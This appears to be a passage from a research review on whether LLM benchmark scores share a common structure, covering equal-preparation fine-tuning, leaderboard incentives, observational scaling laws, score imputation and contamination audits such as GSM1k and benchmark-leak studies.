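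Range restriction also limits what the 86% share implies about leading models, which differ less in scale than Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-14B do. Equal preparation would probably raise the correlations between benchmarks for leading models too, but there is no reason to expect the same first-component share.

The experiment included no frontier models. Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to train models above 14 billion parameters, and they note that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy. The benchmarks are mostly old and short. In 22 of the 24, a model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. None of the 24 involves using tools or completing a long task, and the only test of written-out mathematics is GSM8K.

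The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, most of them very small, did not improve on them with fine-tuning. This favours benchmarks on which fine-tuning works. They dropped another because its ranking of models in direct evaluation ran opposite to nearly all the others. That exclusion made the method's gain look smaller, because it raised the starting figure of 0.52.

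Results for frontier models could differ in either direction. Their developers have already trained them on a wide range of tasks, so simple format failures should be rarer, and equal fine-tuning would have less to correct. But these developers also spend far more on preparation than the makers of Pythia did. If they prepare their models for different tasks, a few thousand more examples might not even out the differences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also warn that training on private task data could be hard to correct for.

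### Practice without an answer key

Fine-tuning every model requires suitable training data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. The choice of data can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

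Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it.

Apart from one answered question, the model receives no outside information about what is correct, so any improvement must come mostly from making its existing abilities more reliable. Training on the test questions could cause overfitting, so Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

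Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that equal preparation made the benchmarks' rankings of models more similar. The correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. GSM8K's agreement with a benchmark made from variations on its own problems was already high and stayed high. These results from a separate group, using a different kind of training, support Zhang and colleagues' finding, but they cover only three mathematics tests.

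Wang and Heckel then used the method to re-examine claims about reasoning. Several teams had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics and reported scores averaging 27 points above the original model's. After Wang and Heckel gave the original and the fine-tuned versions the same practice, the average gap nearly disappeared, and the original beat several of the fine-tuned versions.

For example, a base version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.6% on MATH500, and a fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After equal practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The base model needed so little help to reach 40% that a lack of mathematical ability clearly wasn't the main reason for its 0.6% score. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, the same two models scored 9.6% and 12.5% after practice. The fine-tuned model therefore still solved about 30% more of these problems, although the gap was only about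 three points.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. A safer conclusion is that most of these gains were easy to reproduce. Part of the original gap may also have come from differences in test conditions, since the direct scores came from other teams' papers. The practice was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training some of the fine-tuned versions had already received.

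DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This makes sense, because a stronger teacher can supply methods that a model almost never finds on its own, which voting among the model's own answers can't do. Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have held back a model that had learned to reason at length. Training aimed at mathematics can therefore produce an advantage that equal practice doesn't remove, which matters when interpreting residuals.

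The method also worked on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark with no training set in which models diagnose patients from hospital records, choosing among four conditions. Practice raised Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9%, slightly below chance, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B's from 69.4% to 86%. Low scores on an unfamiliar test can therefore come from its format. This makes it harder to compare advertised benchmarks with unseen ones, since a new test might correlate weakly with the others only because some models haven't learned how to answer it.

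Majority voting doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs may look different. It can also fail badly if the model doesn't already understand the task. Without the first stage, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer each time was enough to earn the reward.

### Should rankings reward preparation?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt compares benchmarking to an exam and says that a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test." Identifying the better student requires adjusting for differences in preparation. Older machine-learning benchmarks did this by supplying the training data as well as the test. Language model benchmarks usually supply only the test, so each developer decides how much to prepare its model.

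Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks broken but fixable and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." His work with Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo focuses on model rankings. In earlier fields such as image recognition, rankings often carried over from one dataset to another even when scores did not.

The model that performs best after equal preparation isn't always the right choice, though. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own work should care about potential, but someone who will use it as released should care about direct performance, including whatever the developer prepared it to do. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend using both kinds of evaluation.

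### A contest between developers

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, use game theory to ask why developers keep preparing for particular tests. The designer of a leaderboard moves first and chooses an amount Δ of benchmark-specific training to give every model. An ordinary leaderboard has Δ = 0. Each developer then chooses an extra amount e. A model of ability a gets a score v(a, Δ + e), and its developer's payoff is

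payoff = R(rank) − cost(e)

where R is the reward for a given place in the ranking. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and the weaker of two developers can take the lead by spending 2. It will, because moving up is worth 6. The stronger developer then spends a little to retake the lead, and the weaker one responds. Eventually overtaking costs more than 6 and the weaker developer gives up. The stronger one no longer needs to spend so much, so it cuts back, and the contest starts again.

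Chen and colleagues prove that this instability is general under three main assumptions about scores:

- With equal preparation, a more capable model scores higher.
- Preparation brings diminishing returns, and scores eventually level off.
- The extra preparation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

They also assume that each additional unit of preparation costs at least as much as the last, that developers know one another's abilities, and that ties don't favour the weaker model. Under these assumptions, the only possible equilibrium has no developer doing extra preparation. The last-placed developer gains nothing from effort that leaves it last, so it stops. The next one up can then stop as well, and so on to the top.

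That equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the reward it gains. Otherwise, no equilibrium exists. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks create games without an equilibrium, but under their theorem this depends on costs and rewards, and they did not measure the rewards of real leaderboards. The proof also covers only definite choices of effort, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random.

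Train-before-test (which they call tune-before-test) can restore the equilibrium by making overtaking more expensive. Chen and colleagues fitted curves in which a score, after a logit transformation, rises in proportion to log(1 + preparation). If two neighbouring models have the same lowest and highest possible scores, their curves imply

catch-up effort = (1 + e₀)(1 + Δ)^(1/γ) − (1 + Δ)

where e₀ is the effort needed without any common training and γ is the weaker model's rate of improvement divided by the stronger model's. For the pair that was hardest to stabilize, they estimated e₀ at 13.7 and γ at 0.33. With Δ = 4, the catch-up effort rises from 13.7 to about 1,900. A small amount of common training can have this effect because the stronger model learns faster from it and because the easiest gains are gone.

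They tested the assumptions on five Qwen2.5 models, using size to represent ability. Without common training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the models' ranking on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. After 3,000 common steps, the fitted curves imply that a change would take at least 384,668 more. That is more than 100 times their longest training run, so the number shouldn't be taken literally. The steep rise in the extra steps needed is more credible than its exact size, at least within this family of models.

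The game concerns one benchmark at a time. Chen and colleagues allow a model's ability to be a weighted mix of several abilities, with different weights for each benchmark. Two leaderboards could therefore both be in equilibrium, with no extra preparation, and still rank the models differently. The theory offers an explanation of why uneven preparation persists and how equal training could discourage it, but the evidence that correlations would then rise comes from the experiments.

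Other leaderboard rules could affect correlations by influencing whether developers build models with similar or different strengths. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how leaderboards based on users' preferences affect the diversity of models. It cites work by Donahue and Raghavan, who found that ranking models by their plain win rate can encourage developers to make similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage specialization.

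## Does the old structure still predict new models?

Researchers can also test whether the shared structure has weakened by fitting a formula that links benchmark scores in existing models and applying it to later ones. If developers have raised particular scores without the abilities that used to go with them, the formula should mispredict the later models, and the direction of the errors should suggest which scores rose.

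Predictions can fail even when correlations stay the same. Suppose every new model gains 20 points in mathematics and none on other benchmarks. The correlations among the new models don't change, but an old formula that predicts mathematics from the other scores gives results 20 points too low. Conversely, if new models are merely closer together in ability, their correlations fall while the formula still predicts accurately.

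### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers usually fit one to a single family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, because performance increases with compute at different rates in different families. Most families have only three to five models, too few for a reliable fit.

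In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fit one formula to many model families by measuring scale with benchmark scores instead of compute. This formula, an observational scaling law, predicts a model's score on one task from a few components of its scores on other benchmarks. They used 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag.

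They began by reducing the eight scores to three principal components:

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

Here Bᵢ is a model's score on benchmark i, S is its position on the three components, and γᵢ contains that benchmark's weights. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the three together about 97%. The first was close to a general average, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance, so those with widely spread scores had more influence.

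Within each family, the components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

C is training compute, and θ and ν vary by model family. Within families that had a consistent training recipe, this line explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component.

The last formula is an S-shaped (logistic) curve from the components to the new task:

predicted score = (1 − h) + h / (1 + exp(−(β · S + α)))

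The weights β and the constant α are fitted to models with known scores on the task, and 1 − h is the lowest score the curve allows, which was zero for most tasks. This step doesn't need C, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret.

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. They chose tasks on which scores had seemed to jump from chance to high accuracy, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The components predicted the larger models' scores much better than compute did. They predicted scores on transliteration into the phonetic alphabet less well, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covered that skill.

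They also predicted scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, holding out the top 10% of models. The predictions were accurate, but this tested only two models on AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2) and one on AgentBoard (GPT-4). When they held out 20% of the AgentBench models instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

The cleanest evidence comes from "Observational Scaling Laws", which published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 405B, so nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the results. They predicted the new models' performance well, and better than training compute did, although predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were slightly off. But the test covered only about four months and ended just as reasoning models arrived. It also used base models,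 which have not been through the later stages of training where developers can most easily target a benchmark.

### What the method allows for

An observational scaling law can still hold when developers change how they train models. Phi-2, a small model trained partly on synthetic text, used about a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute but scored 58% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 44%. In an observational scaling law, this gap reflects how efficiently each model family turns compute into capability, so the curve relating capability components to task performance can stay the same.

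Some specialization also does not harm the predictions. Extra training on code turned Llama 2 7B into CodeLlama 7B, raising its HumanEval score from 13% to 34% and lowering its MMLU score from 44% to 31%. A single general factor could not represent this trade-off, but the second and third components can. If code training affects a new coding task the same way it affects HumanEval, the prediction for that task will still be right.

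A benchmark-specific gain that the components miss will cause an error. If developers prepare for the task being predicted, its actual score will exceed the prediction. If they prepare for one of the input benchmarks, the prediction will be too high. The published AgentBench formula shows how large the second error could be. The part inside the S-shaped curve is:

2.34 MMLU + 0.82 ARC-Challenge + 0.32 HellaSwag + 0.54 Winogrande + 0.60 TruthfulQA − 0.42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37

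All scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer trains a model on short programming puzzles until its HumanEval score rises by 0.10, without changing its ability as an agent. The formula would then raise the model's predicted AgentBench score, for example from 0.40 to 0.46.

If preparing a model for benchmarks raises its scores on the input benchmarks and the new task together, it causes no prediction error. Accurate predictions, like high correlations, therefore aren't enough to distinguish general ability from broad preparation. Ruan and colleagues note that their assumptions leave out contamination.

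### Which limits have moved

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for changes over a longer period. They estimated the best score developers can realistically reach on a benchmark with a given amount of compute, then checked whether later models exceeded it. Their main data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

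Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not simply take the highest score at each level of compute, because a single unusual model can determine that score. One such model on the leaderboard, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest level of MATH, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but note that other teams usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from overfitting or leaked questions.

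They instead estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, as a function of z, the logarithm of the base model's compute:

boundary(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + bz)))

A boundary was fitted to the scores from each of three successive periods, starting with models evaluated up to June 2024, and each boundary was tested on the period that followed. The last test period ended in March 2025. The fit penalizes a score above the boundary 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which places the boundary at the 98th percentile. If nothing had changed, 98% of the later models would again fall below it.

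| Benchmark | Estimated boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | stayed within it |
| GPQA | 42% | stayed within it |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% | stayed within it |
| MuSR | 54% | stayed within it |
| IFEval | 83% | exceeded it somewhat, mainly in the first test |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | exceeded it, most clearly in the first test |

For the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. That is a fairly loose standard, because the share above the boundary could double from 2% to 4% and still meet it. A boundary that was far too high would also pass, because the share below can't exceed 100%.

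Zhang, Jin and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 open-weight models missing from the leaderboard, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still held as upper limits on every benchmark except MATH, where the advance came mostly from models with a lot of compute.

In a second analysis, based on model size instead of compute, scores rose much more on MATH than on MMLU-Pro. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. After a logit transformation, which allows for the different starting points, the rise on MATH was still more than three times as large. Developers train newer models of a given size on more text (2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, 15 trillion for Llama 3), so extra compute probably explains part of both rises.

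A formula fitted to the early models to predict mathematics scores from knowledge scores would therefore predict much too low a mathematics score for later models. The relation between the benchmarks has changed, but the correlation among the later models has not necessarily weakened.

The cause is less clear. MATH and IFEval are also the two benchmarks on which training after the base stage raises scores most, while on MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary. Either benchmark-specific preparation or better general methods for teaching mathematical reasoning would produce this pattern. The equal-practice experiments suggest that both contributed, since equal practice removed most of the advantage of several mathematics models but not that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

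Developers may have optimized for the other four benchmarks even though the boundaries stayed stable. The method deliberately gives little weight to isolated spikes, so a few models heavily prepared for a benchmark could exceed its boundary without moving it. On the leaderboard's first version, whose benchmarks included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the boundaries rose early and then stopped. By the third period, extra compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. Zhang, Jin and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the tests were too old or badly contaminated.

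### Did scores rise after a test became public?

The same study tests for inflated scores on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. Only models released on or after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the problems. MATH-500 was public before any of the models came out, so scores on it could be inflated for both earlier and later models.

If both scores follow S-shaped curves in compute, their logits should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore fitted

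logit(AIME 2025) = α + β logit(MATH-500) + γ · (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0) + error

A positive γ would mean that later models did better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predicted. Across 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The paper concludes that there is no clear evidence of inflation, though a modest effect remains possible.

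The test also can't rule out a fairly large effect. With a p-value of 0.15, the estimate is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, so the upper end of the 95% interval is about 2.4 times the estimate.

A significant result would not have proved contamination either. AIME problems are harder than most of MATH-500, so better reasoning could have helped the later models more on AIME. The test could also miss inflation. Training on competition mathematics in general might raise both scores together and leave γ at zero, and some models released after February had probably finished training before the problems appeared. The test is best suited to detecting widespread memorization of a single benchmark, and the results show no clear sign of that.

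### Filling in missing scores

BenchPress, the method introduced in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicts any of a model's missing benchmark scores from its other scores. Its developers, Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026, with scores for 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. An August 2026 update has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with scores for 15% of the pairs.

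BenchPress first applies a logit transformation to percentage scores and rescales each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. It then predicts model m's score on benchmark b as

predicted score = model average + benchmark average − overall average + uₘ · v_b

uₘ and v_b each contain two numbers, chosen to fit the known scores with a penalty on large values. The averages capture how strong the model is in general, and the last term corrects for how its strengths match the benchmark. Reversing the transformations gives a prediction in ordinary points.

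Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by repeatedly hiding half of each model's scores and predicting them. The median error was 4.63 points on the May matrix and 4.43 on the August one. Predicting the average for each benchmark gave an error of about 10 points on the May matrix, so the shared structure clearly helps a lot in predicting scores.

Their finding that two components predict missing scores best came from a simpler method than BenchPress, without separate averages. The result was less clear when they held out the 17 newest models and used older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest. Two components were still best for logit scores, but one, two and three did about equally well with raw scores. BenchPress also adds its two components to a model average, so it can use up to three dimensions per model. A small number of dimensions predicts best, but the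 evidence doesn't show that the number is exactly two.

Other methods reached similar accuracy on the May matrix. GPT-5.5, given scores from the five most similar models with all names hidden, had a median error of 4.70 points. With the names visible, the error fell to 3.50, perhaps because the model had memorized some published results. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on artificial matrices. The network was more accurate than kernel ridge regression, a simpler method, on an earlier BenchPress matrix but less accurate on MMLU data. Much of the remaining error probably comes from gaps and inconsistencies in the public scores, which mix different prompts, settings and test software.

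An observational scaling law did worse on the May matrix, with a median error of 5.94 points when it used the eight most widely reported benchmarks. It assumes a nearly complete set of input scores, which this matrix lacks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider it better suited than BenchPress to predicting a strong model's scores from weaker models alone.

### Small typical errors and large exceptions

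BenchPress's average error per model varied about 40-fold. It did worst on models that had few known scores, scored low, lacked step-by-step reasoning, or resembled no other model in the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that it can't reliably predict the scores of a model with an unusual mix of strengths and no close neighbour.

Some benchmarks are also hard to predict. Across almost all the benchmarks, the median size of a benchmark's strongest correlation with any other, positive or negative, was 0.97. But the strongest correlation was only 0.62 for a suite of safety tests and 0.68 for a test of finding information in long conversations. The 0.97 is also inflated, because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, about one unrelated benchmark in 100 would correlate at 0.96 or more by chance.

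The headline error of 4.63 points is a median, so it gives little information about exceptions. If errors follow a bell curve, about one prediction in seven is wrong by more than 10 points. If a twentieth of the scores came from specialized models and were wrong by at least 20 points, the median would rise only to about 4.9.

Specialization can be hard to see even in one model's median error. Suppose a developer raises one of a model's 30 scores by 15 points through targeted training. If that score is hidden, BenchPress will predict it about 15 points too low. It will still predict the other 29 almost as well as before, so the median error will barely change.

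BenchPress has an add-on that estimates how reliable each prediction is, using the disagreement between several methods and the amount of related data. It works well on average, and the fifth of predictions rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points. But it would probably not flag the targeted score in this example, because the model's other scores look ordinary. The largest residuals on each benchmark are therefore more useful than the typical error for detecting benchmark-specific preparation.

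### Random gaps and later releases

Hiding scores at random is a weak test of whether old relations still hold. When the hidden score belongs to a 2026 model, the training data include that model's other scores and those of its contemporaries. If a new way of training has changed how mathematics relates to knowledge, BenchPress can learn the new relation from those scores. The training data may also include a near-duplicate of the hidden score, such as a score on the previous year's edition of the same contest. And because somebody chose to publish every hidden score, the test provides little evidence about results that developers left out.

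Predicting later releases is harder, because the formula must rely on earlier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on models released before it, gave it a few of the new model's scores and used it to predict the rest.

Their error figures include the revealed scores as predictions with zero error, so the results look better as more scores are revealed. The last column of this table shows the effect for a model with 30 known scores. A true median would be at the 50th percentile.

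| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Where that figure falls among the errors on hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points | 48th percentile |
| 5 | 4.83 points | 40th percentile |
| 10 | 2.57 points | 25th percentile |

For such a model, three quarters of the hidden scores would have errors above the reported 2.57 points. The figure for one revealed score is almost unaffected. At 9.20 points, it is about twice the error in the random test, though BenchPress also had much less information about each model. The results show that older models remain useful for predicting new ones, but accuracy may have changed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also included only models with more than 20 published scores, which leaves out the little-tested models that would be hardest to predict.

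One of their experiments comes closer to measuring drift. They sorted the 84 models by release date and used either the oldest or the middle third to predict the newest third's scores, with three scores revealed for each new model. Predictions from the middle third were significantly better (p = 0.002), as expected if the relations between benchmarks gradually change. But the middle third also shares more benchmarks with the newest models and is closer to them in ability, and either advantage could produce the same result.

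Benchmark saturation makes it hard to test the formulas that Ruan and colleagues published in 2024 on the models of 2026. GPT-4 had already scored 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on ARC-Challenge, and even for a model with perfect scores on all seven of its input benchmarks, the AgentBench formula would predict only 0.62. Any model that scored higher on AgentBench would appear to break the old relation, even if its developer had never prepared for that benchmark. A long-term test needs input benchmarks that stay difficult for years, or a scale that links old benchmarks to new ones, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

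## Contamination audits and freshly written test sets

Researchers can look for contamination more directly by writing new questions to match a public benchmark and keeping them out of training data. A model that has memorized some of the public questions should score lower on the new ones. The average drop doesn't matter for correlations, because contamination can weaken them only if some models' scores drop more than others'.

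In the invented example below, four models lose an average of six points on a replication of a public test.

| Model | Public test | New test, equal drops | New test, uneven drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| B | 85 | 79 | 85 |
| C | 80 | 74 | 68 |
| D | 75 | 69 | 75 |

With equal drops, the old and new scores correlate perfectly. With uneven drops, A and B swap ranks, as do C and D, so Spearman's ρ falls to 0.60 and Pearson's r to 0.48. The same uneven drops would lower the correlation only slightly if the models' scores were further apart. Public scores of 90, 65, 40 and 15 would become 78, 65, 28 and 15, which keeps the order and gives an r of 0.98. The correlation in an audit therefore depends on how much the drops vary relative to how much the scores vary.

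In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. The team attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning against the old test.

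### Grade-school arithmetic, rewritten

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. The team, from the training-data supplier Scale AI, hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. For each problem, the writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps, without help from a language model. The team discarded problems that a second group of people answered differently, then chose the final set so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

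Several checks suggested that GSM8K and the new test were equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

These checks could still miss a difference of a few percentage points. In the timed contest, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 problems, or 9% of the average. GPT-2 solves fewer than 1% of the problems on either test.

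The largest drop was 8 points in the published version and 13 in the first preprint. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. The table shows eight of the 63 models. The last column gives results from a prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format.

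| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
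| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test questions out of the training data for only its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, contamination changes the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. Strong models also have less to gain from memorizing the test, since a model that could solve 93% of the problems unaided can gain at most 7 points.

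### Memorization and the order of the models

To test whether memorization caused the drops, the team measured the probability that each open model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models usually assign a higher probability to text from their training data. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the results section gives it as the correlation itself, which fits the reported p-value of 0.03 better.)

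Memorization therefore seems to explain only part of the drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned a fairly low probability to the test questions. Its developers had trained it partly on synthetic data, which may have passed on the reasoning behind GSM8K answers without the questions. The Llemma models, by contrast, did about as well on the new test as on GSM8K, even though their published training data contain a few GSM8K problems.

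In the team's results, the drops changed the ranking very little. The rank correlation between GSM8K and GSM1k is 0.99 across all 63 models and 0.95 among the 28 that scored above 70% on GSM8K. The drops have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in both groups. But GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of 27 points across all the models and only 6.3 among the stronger ones, so the same variation in drops changes the order of the stronger models more. Math-Shepherd, for example, falls from 12th to 20th of the 28.

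We can estimate how much this could weaken GSM8K's correlations with other benchmarks. If memorization caused all the variation in the drops and was unrelated to ability, it would account for about 14% of the variance in the stronger models' GSM8K scores. A correlation of 0.90 with an uncontaminated benchmark would then fall to 0.83, and the same correlation with an equally contaminated benchmark would fall to 0.77.

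The real effect is probably smaller. Chance differences in the questions on each test could alone give the drops a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points. Across the 63 models, the drops under the two prompts correlate at only 0.46, so a large drop under one prompt is weak evidence against any particular model.

Answer format had a much larger effect on scores than memorization did. The team's software took the last number in each response as the answer, so it marked many correct responses wrong. When people read the responses instead, Claude 3 Opus's GSM8K score rose from 80% to 96% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 72% to 93%. Their GSM1k scores rose by similar amounts, so the gap between the two tests hardly changed. But format failures of this size would lower GSM8K's correlation with any benchmark that extracts answers differently, and a replication in the same format can't reveal them.

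### Models that write out the test

A drop in scores on new questions is indirect evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for the test questions themselves in the output of four open base models from Chinese companies. The study gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. It counted another benchmark question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which were in the prompt. After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including a spelling mistake in the original.

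The study covered 20 benchmarks. It also recalculated every score with no credit for leaked questions.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

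ERNIE drops from first to last, and the rank correlation between the two sets of averages is −0.8. Leakage also varies greatly between benchmarks. ERNIE reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but nothing from HellaSwag or MATH-500. In the score decomposition, such uneven leakage is close to independent preparation.

But giving no credit for leaked questions assumes that the model could not have answered any of them without memorizing them, which ERNIE's scores suggest is false. The 19.9% of GSM8K questions that it did not write out contributed 17.2 points to its score of 91.2%, so it answered about 86% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, the figures were 97% and 99%. If ERNIE had answered the leaked GSM8K questions at the lower rate, its score would have fallen by about 5 points instead of 74.

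ERNIE would lose first place to Hy3-preview if about 35% of the credit both models received for leaked questions came from memorization. On GSM8K, comparing leaked questions with the others suggests that only about 6% did. That estimate may be too low, because ERNIE could have trained on questions it didn't write out. The leaks are clear, but their effect on the order of the four models is uncertain.

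The method can miss leaks as well. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with many more tests, yet ERNIE's leak rate on it was only 6%, probably because the reference solutions differ. The strict matching rule can also produce false positives. All four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of Winogrande, whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one by slightly changing the other.

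### Coding agents and familiar tasks

The same study repeated two recent investigations of coding agents. One looked for knowledge of hidden tests in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving the task included possible hidden requirements that it hadn't been given. This happened on one task with its predecessor, Kimi K3.

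One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Music textbooks also give standard ranges, so some of these matches may be good guesses. The rise from one task to nine is harder to explain by guessing, although an automatic judge did the counting.

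In the other investigation, researchers made small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study, but similar to each other. They suggest that either both models depend on familiarity with the original tasks or the changes made the tasks harder. Under either explanation, Kimi still ranks ahead of DeepSeek.

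In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) found less even gaps among frontier models. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks that require agents to find and combine outside tools, such as search engines, databases and maps. They randomly split the tasks into two halves of 500, published one and kept the other private, and tested 20 models on both.

Nineteen models scored higher on the public half, and one, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.8 points lower. OpenAI's six models had the largest gaps, which ranged from 7.0 to 9.6 points and averaged 8.4. The average gap was 5.2 points for Google, 4.8 for Anthropic and 3.8 for the open models.

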